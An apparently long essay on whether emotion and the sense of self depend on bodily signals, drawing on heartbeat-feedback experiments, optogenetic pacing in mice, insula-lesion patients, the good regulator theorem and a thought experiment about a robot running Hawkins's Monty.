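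The usual rule for combining signals predicts that the sound of a fast heart should raise a cyclist's estimate of her effort and the sound of a slow heart should lower it. Suppose her legs and lungs indicate an effort of 13, with a precision of 3, and the sound of a fast heart indicates 17, with a precision of 1. The combined estimate is 13 + (1 ÷ 4) × 4, or 14. If a slow heart indicates 9, with the same precision, the estimate should fall to 12. Iodice and colleagues had expected the fall to be smaller than the rise, because a cyclist who underestimates her effort may hurt herself. So they think the brain considers the harm a mistake could do as well as the reliability of the signals. This would suit a system built for control better than one built for accuracy, as Seth and Friston would expect.

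But the men heard the false heartbeats rather than feeling them. The experiment shows that evidence about the heart can change a bodily feeling even when the heart is doing nothing unusual. It doesn't show how much the heart's real signals contribute.

A later experiment with 34 participants, *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, found a sign that the brain may treat such sounds as signals from the body. When people who were waiting for a painful stimulus heard a heart beating faster than their own, their real heart rate fell by 0.36 to 0.38 standard deviations compared with the other sounds. If the brain keeps heart rate near a set point, it should slow the heart when it takes it to be racing. But the effect was small and only just reached significance. Slower sounds produced no clear change, and Iodice's cyclists showed no such correction.

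The evidence on emotion is weaker. In *Modulation of Emotional Appraisal by False Physiological Feedback during fMRI*, 12 volunteers looked at faces while hearing what they believed was their own pulse. Iodice and colleagues report that a falsely fast pulse made neutral faces seem more emotionally intense. *Influences of heart rate feedback and autistic traits on affective mindreading* did not find a general effect of this kind. Its participants seem to have used the heartbeat as a clue about someone else, because they judged a gambling partner to be in a worse mood when they heard a fast heartbeat, but their ratings of their own feelings did not change with it.

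### Speeding up a mouse's heart

To test whether the heart itself can affect emotion, researchers have to change the heartbeat without changing anything else. Drugs that speed the heart also act elsewhere in the body, and electrical stimulation of the vagus nerve affects breathing. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, avoided these side effects in mice. They used a virus to carry the gene for a light-sensitive protein into the heart muscle, then fitted each mouse with a small vest that had a light on the chest. Each pulse of light passed through the skin and triggered a heartbeat. In the main tests, the light drove the heart at 900 beats a minute for half a second in every two seconds. Control mice wore the same vest but lacked the protein.

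| Test | Paced mice | Control mice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chambers, with pacing in only one | 16 | 16 | Paced mice did not avoid the pacing |
| Raised maze with exposed and sheltered arms | 16 | 16 | Paced mice spent less time on the exposed arms |
| Open arena | 9 | 5 | Paced mice avoided the centre |
| Pressing a lever for water | 8 | 8 | No difference |
| The same, with a shock after 10% of presses | 8 | 8 | Paced mice pressed more slowly, and three gave up before the end |

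The published statistics imply that the interaction with pacing accounts for about 12% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the maze and 37% in the lever task with shocks. Pacing the heart at 660 beats a minute, within a mouse's normal range, had no effect, so the heart's speed mattered, not just the use of light to control it.

This result partly supports William James's view, since a change that began in the heart made the animals behave more fearfully. But a racing heart alone doesn't seem to be enough for fear, because the mice didn't avoid the chamber where their hearts raced. They became more cautious only where there was a possible threat. This fits the view, held in different forms by Schachter and Singer, Barrett, and Seth, that the brain interprets bodily signals in light of the situation.

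Hsueh and colleagues then looked for the part of the brain responsible. Pacing made neurons in the back of the insula more active, so they used a second light to silence that area while the heart was racing. On the day with shocks, all six mice with a silenced insula completed their 50 presses, though their rate of pressing recovered only partly. Only one of the six mice with a working insula completed them. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex instead made no difference.

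Silencing the back of the insula did not make mice bolder when their hearts were beating normally, so this region seems to carry the heart's influence on caution rather than generate caution itself. This fits Barrett and Simmons's earlier claim that signals from the body arrive there.

This experiment is the best evidence so far that a signal from an organ can change an emotional state, though the groups were small and the experimenters knew which mice had the protein. Software tracked the animals' movements, which limits the bias that knowledge could introduce. Mice also can't describe their feelings, so a reader who doubts that caution in mice involves any feeling can accept the results as a finding about behaviour.

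### Why counting heartbeats is a poor test

Researchers who study people often take a cheaper route. They measure how well each person senses her own heart and check whether good sensers have stronger emotions or a firmer sense of their own body. *Interoception*, a critical review of the field, explains that such tests of the heart remain the dominant measure of how accurately people sense their bodies. In the most common one, a participant sits quietly and counts her heartbeats without taking her pulse. *Interoception and stress* gives the formula for her score:

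score = 1 − (|actual beats − counted beats| ÷ actual beats)

Suppose the woman's heart beats 60 times in 45 seconds. She feels 30 of the beats, counts 30 and scores 0.5. Her brother's heart beats at the same rate, but he feels nothing. He knows that hearts usually beat about 70 times a minute, guesses that 45 seconds have passed and answers 52. He scores 0.87, so the test ranks him above his sister even though only she felt any heartbeats.

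Scores on heartbeat-counting tests change when experimenters tell people to count only the beats they are sure about. In 2018, Olivier Desmedt and colleagues argued that the scores largely reflect guesses about heart rate. A person can therefore score well because she knows her resting pulse or is good at judging time.

In another kind of test, participants judge whether a series of tones matches their heartbeat. Vabba and colleagues, for example, played tones either 200 or 500 milliseconds after each beat's electrical peak. Knowing their usual heart rate doesn't help participants, but they must compare a faint sensation in the chest with a sound, so a low score could mean that they are bad at the comparison. The test also needs many trials. With the 20 that Vabba and colleagues used, a participant who only guessed would have about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, and anyone who scored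 below 15 would be hard to tell from a guesser.

These problems may explain why one well-known finding has not been replicated. Vabba and colleagues recount that early research suggested people who sensed their heartbeats accurately were less susceptible to the ordinary rubber hand illusion. Several teams then failed to find this link, and two later papers, *Revisiting the relationship between illusory hand ownership induced by visuotactile synchrony* and *Influence of interoception and body movement on the rubber hand illusion* (Kaneno, Pasqualotto and Ashida, 2024), did not find it either. Because the measure is so poor, these failures are only weak evidence that the body plays no part, but they do remove one piece of evidence that it does. Suzuki's finding that the flashing hand had more effect on people who were more sensitive to their heartbeats needs the same caution.

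None of this affects the mouse experiment, because Hsueh and colleagues changed the heartbeat themselves and did not rely on how well the mice could sense it.

### When the body stops reacting

All of these experiments add to the body's signals or distort them. To learn whether feeling depends on these signals, researchers have to study people who have lost some of them.

In pure autonomic failure, a degenerative disease, the nerves that control the heart and blood vessels gradually stop working. *Relationships Between Cardiovascular Autonomic Profile and Work Ability* puts its prevalence in Europe at between one and nine people per million. Patients' blood pressure falls when they stand up, and their hearts don't race under stress. If fear depends on bodily agitation, as James thought, these patients should hardly feel it. But Hugo Critchley and colleagues, who scanned a group of them in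 2001, described only a slight blunting of emotional experience.

People with Parkinson's disease, which can also damage the autonomic nerves, show a similar split. The patients in *Facial feedback and autonomic responsiveness reflect impaired emotional processing in Parkinson's Disease* sweated less than healthy people in response to unpleasant and exciting pictures, but were just as good at judging which pictures were pleasant and which were arousing. These judgements don't show that the patients were moved by the pictures, since someone who felt nothing might still recognise that a picture of a snarling dog is supposed to be frightening.

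These diseases mainly stop the brain's commands from reaching the organs. Many of the nerves that carry signals back to the brain still work, but there are fewer bodily changes for them to signal. The patients therefore show that people can have emotions without a strong bodily reaction, but not that they can have emotions without information about the body.

A broken spinal cord interrupts signals in both directions between the brain and body. In 1966, George Hohmann, a psychologist who had such an injury himself, interviewed 25 men with damage at different levels of the cord. Many said that their anger and fear had weakened, and the loss was greater in men with higher injuries, who had lost feeling in more of the body. The reports fit James's theory, but the men were comparing their present emotions with memories from before the injury, and they had also grown older and their lives had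 changed greatly. In 1988, Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues compared injured people with others and found that people with little feedback from the body still reported intense emotions, and that some felt fear more strongly than before their injury.

Even after a complete spinal cord injury in the neck, the brain still receives a good deal of information about the organs. The vagus nerve runs from the chest and abdomen to the brainstem without entering the spinal cord, and the blood carries hormones and sugar to the brain. A spinal injury may therefore weaken the body's signals without coming close to removing them.

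### Patients without an insula

If the signals are hard to remove, damage to the brain areas that receive them might be a better test. In some theories, the insula is the most important of these areas. Its role in the neuroanatomist Bud Craig's theory is so central that a person without an insula should have no feeling self.

Damasio found a patient who could test this. Herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, had completely destroyed the man's insula on both sides. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits*, by Solms and Jaak Panksepp, reprints part of an interview with him. When the interviewer asked what he would think if told that he wasn't there, the man replied, "I'd say you've gone blind and deaf." When the interviewer suggested that his mind belonged to somebody else, the man asked when the brain transplant had taken place. He also had no trouble with the statement "I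 am aware that you are aware that I am aware." In 2013, Damasio and colleagues reported that he still had the full range of feelings, including pain, hunger and pleasure.

The conversation shows that the man understood questions about himself and could joke about them. A skilled talker with dulled feelings might have answered the same way, so the reports of pain and hunger are better evidence of feeling than his jokes.

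Another survivor of herpes encephalitis, known as Roger, had lost even more tissue. The damage on both sides of his brain included the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and much of the medial prefrontal cortex. In *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (2012), Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, including Damasio, found that he recognised himself, knew which actions were his own and had a stable view of his own character. He also had severe amnesia, including for parts of his own life. His case supports the distinction between the self as a bodily presence and the self as a biography, since he had largely kept the first while losing part of the second.

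Roger could suffer too. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) tested his response to pain through his reports, face, voice and bodily reactions. His response to pain was intact and at times excessive. They inferred that the missing brain areas may regulate pain more than they produce the feeling of it.

However, people with a condition called pain asymbolia can tell that something is painful but hardly mind it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases, often with damage to the insula and neighbouring areas. In one series from 1988, all six patients could identify the pain but showed very little emotional reaction. *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion* (Terasawa, Kurosaki and colleagues, 2015) likewise found that damage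 to the insula made people less sensitive to other people's emotions.

A small injury near the insula can take the suffering out of pain, yet the loss of the whole insula did not. Asymbolia may depend on damage to the neighbouring areas or to the connections between them. In the 1960s, the neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed that the injury disconnects the sensory cortex from the amygdala, so that pain no longer sets off an emotion. Alternatively, Roger's brain may have reorganised in the decades between his illness and the tests. If so, the insula might normally contribute to feeling even though he had learned to manage without it.

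A finding about vision suggests how the insula could matter without being essential. According to *The Mind From Within*, people find it slightly harder to detect a picture that appears in time with their heartbeat, and damage to the front of the insula removes this effect. Patients with this damage can still see, but their heart no longer influences what they see, much as the heart no longer influenced how cautious Hsueh's mice were.

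### Explaining feelings that survive

One explanation for these patients is that signals from the body reach the brain by another route. Sahib Khalsa and colleagues tested this with Roger in 2009. They gave him a drug that acts like adrenaline, and he felt his heart pounding much as healthy men did. After they numbed the skin of the chest, the healthy men could still feel their hearts, but Roger could not. He had evidently been feeling his heart beat against his chest wall through touch nerves. Healthy people have this route as well as one through the insula or the anterior cingulate cortex.

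The experiment is a good example of how to test the explanation, because researchers blocked the suspected route and the sensation disappeared. But they tested only whether he could feel his heart. To test emotion the same way, they would have to numb his chest and see whether something frightening scared him less. If it did not, someone who thinks feeling depends on signals from the body could suggest another route, such as hormones in the blood, and researchers would have to block that too.

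Seth and Barrett can give a different explanation. If feelings are mostly predictions, they could continue without signals to correct them, as an amputee can still feel a missing hand. Under the updating rule, a signal with a precision of 0 shifts the estimate by 0 ÷ (old precision + 0) times the error, or 0, so the estimate does not change.

If so, a feeling that has lost its signals should depend on what the person expects and not on what is happening in her body. Experimenters could test this in a patient who has no hunger signals and always eats at noon. They could secretly raise her blood sugar through a drip, or put a clock in her room that runs an hour fast. If her hunger comes from prediction alone, the clock should make her hungry an hour early and the drip should have no effect. If signals still reach her brain by another route, the drip should make her less hungry. Roger seems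 to have had another route for signals from his heart, since he felt it pounding when a drug caused this, but stopped feeling it when his chest was numb.

Persisting predictions would explain the feelings of patients with spinal injuries or autonomic failure better than they would explain Roger's. His illness destroyed the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides, and these are among the areas that Barrett and Simmons think send the predictions. If feeling depends on predictions from these areas, persisting predictions can't easily explain why his feelings survived. Barrett could reply that many areas share the task and that others took over. That may be true of a brain that has had decades to adapt, but it would make the anatomical proposal much less precise.

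Solms can explain these patients most easily, because he thinks feeling comes from the upper brainstem and doesn't need the cortex. Damasio also used the case of the man without an insula to argue that the brainstem contributes to feeling. Neither has to propose another route for the body's signals to reach the cortex, since the brainstem receives signals from the organs before the insula does.

The mouse results are harder for Solms to explain than the patient cases. If the brainstem alone turned a racing heart into anxiety, silencing the insula should not have reduced the anxiety, but it removed most of it. He could answer that the insula told the mouse how to interpret its heartbeat, while the anxiety arose lower in the brain. This fits the finding that silencing the insula did not make mice with a normal heartbeat any less cautious.

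Damaging the brainstem is a difficult way to test the brainstem explanation, because a person in the resulting coma can't report a lack of feeling. Researchers would need an animal that stayed awake, saw and moved normally, but no longer cared about injury or relief. They might try to produce this by briefly silencing the periaqueductal grey, the small midbrain region where Solms thinks the brain ranks its needs. If the animal still learned to avoid harm and seek comfort as before, that would be strong evidence against his account. If it stopped learning to do so, that would be weaker evidence for his account, because the region also controls defensive movements and the animal might feel distress that it could no longer show.

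Each explanation can be tested, but only if its supporters choose it before they see the result. If they can appeal to another route for one patient, persisting predictions for the next and the brainstem for a third, no patient could count as evidence against the theory.

### Needed once, or needed always?

All the patients described so far grew up with working bodies and intact brains, and had spent years learning what fear, hunger and relief were like before they fell ill. Their cases therefore can't show whether someone could develop feelings without signals from the body.

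Children with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome are born without the normal response to carbon dioxide. In 1993, Steven Shea and colleagues found that when patients with the syndrome breathed extra carbon dioxide, they did not feel the desperate need for air that it causes in other people. These patients do have other feelings, so a person who has never had a particular bodily signal may lack the feeling that goes with it and still develop the rest.

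That result supports the idea that particular feelings depend on particular signals, as Solms would expect of needs that the brain keeps separate. It does not show whether a child could develop any feelings if all the signals were missing. No such child exists, because a newborn whose brain had no information about her body could not keep herself alive.

If people need bodily signals only while they are developing, a machine that copied a mature human brain might have feelings with no body of its own to regulate, provided that the right computation is enough for consciousness. If people need the signals at every moment, the copy would also need a body, or at least a constant supply of simulated signals. If the signals influence feeling but aren't necessary for it, Hawkins could leave them out of a machine without losing anything essential.

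The patients rule out some versions of the claim that people need bodily signals at every moment. Fear does not require a racing heart, and a person can be aware of himself and suffer without an insula. But nobody has lost every signal. Roger's brainstem still received signals from his organs, and a person with a broken neck still receives them through her vagus nerve and her blood. A defender of the claim can always say that the remaining signals were enough. To disprove the claim, researchers would need someone who was awake and able to report her feelings while her brain received no signals from her body. Because blood carries some of those signals, stopping them all would also cut off the blood supply that keeps the brain alive.

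## Does regulation differ in kind from other prediction?

Doctors can't remove every bodily signal from a person, but engineers can add such signals to a machine one at a time, which offers another way to ask what Monty lacks. If one more sensor would supply it, Monty already has the right kind of process and needs only another input. If not, Seth, Barrett, Damasio and Solms should be able to say at what point in adding these signals, or in building the rest of the machine, something new appears.

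### One robot in five versions

Suppose Monty runs on a small robot that moves a camera over the objects on a kitchen shelf. Fast scanning heats the robot's processor, which works best between 40°C and 80°C. The table shows what five versions of the robot do if the processor reaches 90°C.

| Version | At 90°C |
|---|---|
| Monty as built | It goes on scanning and has no record of the heat |
| With a temperature sensor on the processor | It records the heat and goes on scanning |
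| With a target range | It scans slowly until the processor is below 80°C |
| With lasting damage | It also slows down, but each minute above 80°C destroys 1% of its stored models for good |
| Self-rebuilding | It also slows down, because too much heat would stop it from replacing its own worn parts, and it would fall apart |

In Hawkins's view, the robot already has some intelligence, and a much more capable version might be conscious. A functionalist could agree, but the four body theorists would say the robot feels nothing.

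The temperature sensor gives the robot interoception in the literal sense of sensing an internal state. Candia-Rivera would call this telemetry, because the reading doesn't affect what the robot does. The sensor also fits badly into Monty's design, because every message must contain a location and an orientation, and a temperature has no orientation. An engineer could work around this by entering the sensor's fixed place on the circuit board as the location and "upwards" as the orientation.

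Monty's usual scoring would then give odd results. Suppose it has stored the processor as an object with a temperature of 60°C. Three readings of 60°C would bring that hypothesis's score to 1, 3 and then 5, as for the painted cylinder. Three readings of 90°C would bring it to 0, 1 and then 2. The score would keep rising while the processor overheated, because the invented orientation would match every time and a wrong temperature never subtracts a point. If Monty had also stored a processor at 90°C, it would identify the overheated processor as a different object.

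Since Clay and colleagues allow for models of abstract spaces, an engineer could instead treat temperature as a position on a line, with scanning moving the processor up and resting moving it down. A meal could likewise move blood sugar up its own line. Monty could then predict the next reading from what it had just done. But Monty works out a camera's new location from the movement it ordered, whereas blood sugar keeps changing after a meal while the person sits still. The line also doesn't mark either end as bad. These are gaps in the current design, not proof that bodily signals need a different kind of prediction.

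*From Maps to Metabolism* reports a more general objection from Alexander Lerchner. A sensor turns heat into a voltage, a converter turns the voltage into a number, and the program handles only the number. Lerchner thinks it is a mistake to suppose that processing such numbers could produce a subject of experience, and he calls this mistake the transduction fallacy. His argument concerns computation in general, so if he is right, neither a temperature sensor inside the body nor a camera facing outward helps to produce such a subject.

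With a target range, the robot begins to regulate itself. Parts of the design already point this way. According to *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, a thread on the project's forum, every learning module can generate goal states from the models it knows. Clay and colleagues mention regulating a smart home as a possible use. However, the mechanism that would let a goal state switch the robot from fast scanning to slow is future work, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *Interpret Goal States in Motor System & Switch Policies*.

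On Seth's account of emotion, this version gains something important because the robot now uses a model of its internal state to control that state. But control alone can't be enough, since most computers already slow their processors when they overheat, whatever program is running. The robot would do more if it learned that fast scanning adds 4°C a minute. At 74°C, with two minutes of fast scanning ahead, it would predict 82°C and slow down early. This is allostasis, and the robot would achieve it with a forecast much like Monty's prediction of what the next patch of a cup should look like.

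Solms would want the robot to have more than one need. Suppose its charger stands next to a hot stove. When its battery is low and its processor is hot, it can't recharge and cool down at the same time. Solms thinks the robot would have the beginnings of feeling if it had to infer both needs from unreliable readings, keep them separate and choose between them. None of the five versions does this, but an engineer could add it to any version that has a target range. For Solms, then, the robot's organisation matters more than how easily it breaks.

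Man and Damasio would count the lasting damage as a gain, because the robot now has something to lose. Its temperature is also close to being an essential variable in Ashby's sense. Yet at 60°C, the fragile and robust robots have the same sensor and target and run the same program. If only the fragile robot feels anything at that moment, the difference must come from what would happen if it overheated, which a functionalist would find hard to accept. Damasio could reply that vulnerability matters through its effects over a lifetime, as damage and near misses change what the robot learns, but then two robots that had never overheated should still be alike.

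The self-rebuilding robot meets the condition that Seth adds in his argument for biological naturalism. *From Maps to Metabolism* also ties consciousness to physical processes grounded in metabolism, while leaving room for artificial consciousness. A functionalist would say that the robot had gained only a better way to repair itself. Both sides could accept, though, that rebuilding changes what sets the robot's temperature limit. An engineer chose 80°C for the earlier versions and could have chosen 70°C, but the limit for a robot that has to keep rebuilding itself depends on what its parts can survive.

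### Set points and goal states

The case against treating regulation as special starts from active inference. In this theory, a bodily set point and the goal of reaching for a cup are both predictions that the brain holds firm until action makes them true. The control rule that warms a cold body towards 37°C could also move a hand towards the cup, using centimetres instead of degrees.

Monty handles targets and descriptions in a similar way. A goal state is an ordinary message that the receiving module treats as something to bring about. "The camera is at the handle" is a description if it comes from a sensor and a target if it comes from a goal-state generator. So neither theory needs a special kind of signal for regulation, because whether a signal is a target depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

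One remaining difference is how long the target lasts. Monty can drop the goal of reaching the handle once the camera gets there, but a body must keep regulating its temperature for as long as it lives. This is only a difference of degree, since a programmer can write a goal that never expires, like the one a thermostat has.

A more serious reply is that Monty comes to no harm when it fails to reach a goal. If the camera never gets to the handle, the trial times out and the next one starts. But a person can die if her brain makes a faulty prediction about a set point such as her blood sugar level. Seth suggests that if someone's brain came to expect low blood sugar all the time, she might stop looking for food, and he wonders whether this could help to explain eating disorders.

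The reply is correct about the stakes, but stakes don't always change the process. Suppose one thermostat controls an empty water bath and an identical one controls an incubator holding a premature baby. A failure matters far more in the incubator, yet both thermostats work the same way. To show that regulation is a different kind of process, the body theorists need a case in which the consequences of failure change how the system works.

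Ashby's homeostat consisted of four connected units, each with a metal needle in a trough of water. Ordinary feedback kept the needles near the centre. When a needle moved too far out, the unit changed its own electrical connections at random and kept doing so until the needles settled. As Seth explains, the machine had two levels of feedback, one that corrected the variable and another that changed how the first level worked when it failed. Ashby called such systems ultrastable.

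Monty has nothing quite like this. When the evidence for its best hypothesis stops growing, it tries other hypotheses but keeps the same rules for scoring and moving. In the homeostat, an essential variable can change the rules themselves. That difference in organisation is a better candidate for what Monty lacks than a temperature sensor. But it doesn't require a living body, since Ashby's machine was made of magnets, wires and water. It doesn't require an internal variable either, since an engineer could make Monty rewrite its scoring rules whenever it misidentified too many mugs.

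A need might also affect which things a system learns to tell apart. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) questions the usual division between a model of how things are and a measure of how good they are, and explores the alternative that both develop together from a goal. A thirsty animal, for example, might learn to sort pools into safe and foul before it learned anything about their shapes. An engineer who added thirst to a finished Monty would get a system that valued water but still divided the world by the shapes of surfaces. If needs shape models in this way, adding a need at the end would produce a different model from starting with one. Hawkins can point out that Monty learned household objects well without any needs, but it was tested only on distinctions its designers had built it to make.

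### What the good regulator theorem proves

Seth also relies on a result from cybernetics to connect regulation with modelling. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anything that controls a complicated system has to model it. They concluded that the brain, as a regulator for its owner's survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

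In the proof, a regulator responds to each state of a system with an action, and the state and action together produce an outcome. Conant and Ashby measure the regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower when the outcomes are more predictable. If a heating system leaves a room at 20°C half the time and at 22°C the other half, the entropy is 1 bit. If it leaves the room at 20°C three quarters of the time, the entropy falls to about 0.81 bits, and if it always does, the entropy is 0.

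Now suppose that on cold days a regulator sometimes acts so that the room ends up at 20°C and sometimes so that it ends up at 22°C. It could lower the entropy by always aiming for whichever outcome is more common overall, so it wasn't yet the best possible regulator. The best regulator must therefore produce a single outcome for each state. It might still have two equally good ways of doing so, such as a gas heater and an electric one, and choose between them at random. Conant and Ashby call that unnecessary complexity. Without it, each state of the system leads to exactly one action:

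action = h(state of the system)

This rule, h, is what they mean by a model. They acknowledge that a regulator can succeed equally well without being a model in this sense, but such a regulator is unnecessarily complicated.

That is a very weak sense of "model". *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, an online essay, points out that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a device that merely copied its input to its output could qualify. The essay then gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Information must arrive in stages, storing it must use limited resources, and later information must be able to change what the regulator has to do. For example, a woman hears the weather forecast at breakfast and learns only at noon whether she will be cycling or hanging out washing. To choose well in either case, she has to remember how likely it is to rain.

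The theorem also doesn't account for needs. It measures only how predictable the outcomes are, so a system that always kept a patient at 30°C would count as a perfect regulator. To rule this out, somebody has to specify which temperatures are good.

Control engineers have a more rigorous relative of the theorem, the internal model principle. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that, under certain conditions, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a daily cycle of heat and cold, a controller needs an internal process that also follows a daily cycle. This result about models is stronger than the theorem, but it applies to factories as well as bodies.

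*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to systems that can't see everything around them. An observer first chooses a set of good states, such as a room between 19°C and 25°C or a body at a healthy temperature. If the system can stay within that set indefinitely from some starting point, the observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its environment. These beliefs change consistently as new signals arrive, and they always imply that the goal is being met. The theorem applies in the same way whether the system regulates a room or itself, and in both cases the beliefs are about the environment.

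That last result gives Seth some support, since it connects regulating a body with modelling the world. Conant and Ashby illustrate the connection with a cow. If the cow's blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when experimenters blow icy air past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because the skin has already detected the cold. Keeping track of the air therefore helps the cow regulate its blood temperature better.

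However, the belief can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues apply their theorem to a doorstop, which keeps a door open just by being there. An observer can attribute to it the belief that all is well, but has little reason to take this seriously, since the belief never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the observer decides what counts as the system's goal. They suggest that biology might justify one choice, perhaps by counting a state as good if the system still exists in it. That would fit the self-rebuilding robot, but they have not worked this idea out mathematically.

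Even if every good regulator has a model, neither version of the theorem implies that every system with a good model regulates something. Monty can therefore have a detailed model of a mug without having anything to keep steady, and the theorem gives no reason to think its model is worse for that.

### Visceral cortex is still cortex

Hawkins could make a better argument from anatomy than the one he usually makes. In Barrett's account, the areas that send predictions to the heart, lungs and gut include parts of two cortical regions, the cingulate and the insula. If the whole neocortex runs one algorithm, as Hawkins believes, that algorithm already helps to regulate a body. A machine that copied the algorithm could model a body too, if engineers gave it one.

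The project's developers expect the algorithm to be this general. In markellingsen's forum thread *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, Viviane Clay says that the team is not modelling the prefrontal cortex separately because it expects the same basic mechanism everywhere. Hawkins told The Jim Rutt Show that every column, even in the primary visual cortex, has a motor output from cells in the fifth layer. This fits well with Barrett's account of the anatomy, in which the areas that she thinks control the organs have large deep layers. Those areas may be doing what every column does, with an output that goes to the gut instead of the eyes or hands.

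The weak point is still the missing or faint fourth layer. The visceral areas might run a reduced version of the algorithm or a different one, and the appearance of their cells can't show which. Some of these areas may also be older than the neocortex. Hawkins could then exclude them from his claim, but he would lose the argument that his algorithm already regulates a body.

If the argument works, Hawkins is right that regulating a body needs no new kind of cortical circuit. The body would be one more thing to model, with unusual sensors and unusual muscles. But the argument also weakens his claim that the neocortex is like a map. In the forum thread, Clay compares asking about Monty's ethics to asking whether a map has ethics. Unlike a map, part of the human cortex changes the thing it models, which is the body. A design that leaves that part out copies only selected areas of the cortex,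 and it may be neutral partly because of what was left out.

Damasio and Solms can accept all this and still say that the cortex doesn't set the body's requirements. A column that predicts body temperature could learn that it is usually 37°C, but that wouldn't make 37°C a requirement. The requirement seems to come largely from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Roger lived for decades without an insula or an anterior cingulate cortex, so these areas can't be essential for keeping a body alive. The anatomical argument therefore shows at most that Monty could learn to predict and steer a body. Engineers would still have to supply the set points, which agrees with Hawkins's view that goals come from outside the cortex.

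Engineers could test the argument by connecting Monty to a simulated body with levels of energy, water and heat. They would use the same learning module that Monty uses for mugs, unchanged, and see whether it could learn how meals and exercise change those levels. If it could, regulation would need only new inputs and targets. If they had to write new rules for messages and scoring, as the processor example suggests, regulation would differ from object recognition at least in the kind of model it uses, though that difference might be small.

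### A self without bodily need

Even if regulation is special, a sense of self might not depend on it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in *Being No One* (2003) that the self is not a thing inside us. In his view, the brain has a model of the whole person, but the person can't recognise it as a model, so she takes its contents to be herself. In 2009, he and the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke proposed that the simplest sense of self consists of identifying with a body, being located somewhere and having a perspective, and that it doesn't require agency. Metzinger has also drawn on reports of dreams and out-of-body experiences in which people seem to be only a point in space. If the reports are accurate, a person can have a sense of self without seeming to have a body.

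Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher at Monash University, bases the self on prediction. In *Why Should Any Body Have a Self?* (2017), he and John Michael argue that the self is a model of hidden causes inside the agent. A brain that predicts its signals has to allow for the effects of its own actions. When a cup's handle seems to shift to the left, either somebody has moved the cup or the viewer has moved her head. Over longer periods, she can predict her experiences better if she knows her own habits and preferences, such as a tendency to leave too late for the train. The same model therefore includes her viewpoint, agency and memory.

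Seth accepts part of this, namely that a perceiver has to account for her own contribution. In *Inference to the Best Prediction*, his reply to a commentary, he suggests that perceptions seem unreal when the brain fails to separate causes in the world from those that depend on the perceiver.

This account doesn't obviously require hunger or a body temperature. Monty already keeps track of where its camera is and predicts what a movement will reveal. To have the kind of self Hohwy describes, it would also need to tell its own movements from those of objects, and to keep a lasting record of what it tends to do. Both seem to extend what it does now. A functionalist and a biological naturalist would still disagree about whether the machine would experience being that self.

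The body theorists can reply that the brain needs a way to decide which of the things it models is "me". Seth, citing Metzinger among others, notes that only the body constantly supplies the brain with internal signals. A person who leaves the room can no longer see the cup she left there, but her brain still receives signals from her heart. This is good reason to think that bodily signals anchor the human self. But those signals include proprioception as well as interoception, and a robot's joints also supply constant readings. The anchor must always be present, but it doesn't have to be something the robot needs.

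They can also reply that when people dream of being a point in space, their brains are still regulating their hearts and breathing. The dreams show that a person can have a sense of self without being aware of her body, but not that she could have one without that regulation.

Their most important reply concerns what would matter to such a self. A machine with a viewpoint, agency and a memory might represent that it was about to be dismantled and be indifferent, as Hawkins expects. Damasio would deny that it had a point of view at all, because no feeling would accompany its images. Metzinger doesn't go that far, but he holds that suffering requires negative feeling in addition to consciousness and a self-model, so on his view a machine could have a self and be unable to suffer.

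Depersonalisation offers some evidence about what a self is like when bodily feeling is weak. People with the condition know who and where they are and remember their lives, but they feel unreal or detached from themselves. Seth suggests that their brains may give too little precision to signals from inside the body. If so, viewpoint and memory can survive while the feeling of being a real, living person fades. But the condition usually distresses people, so they still have feelings.
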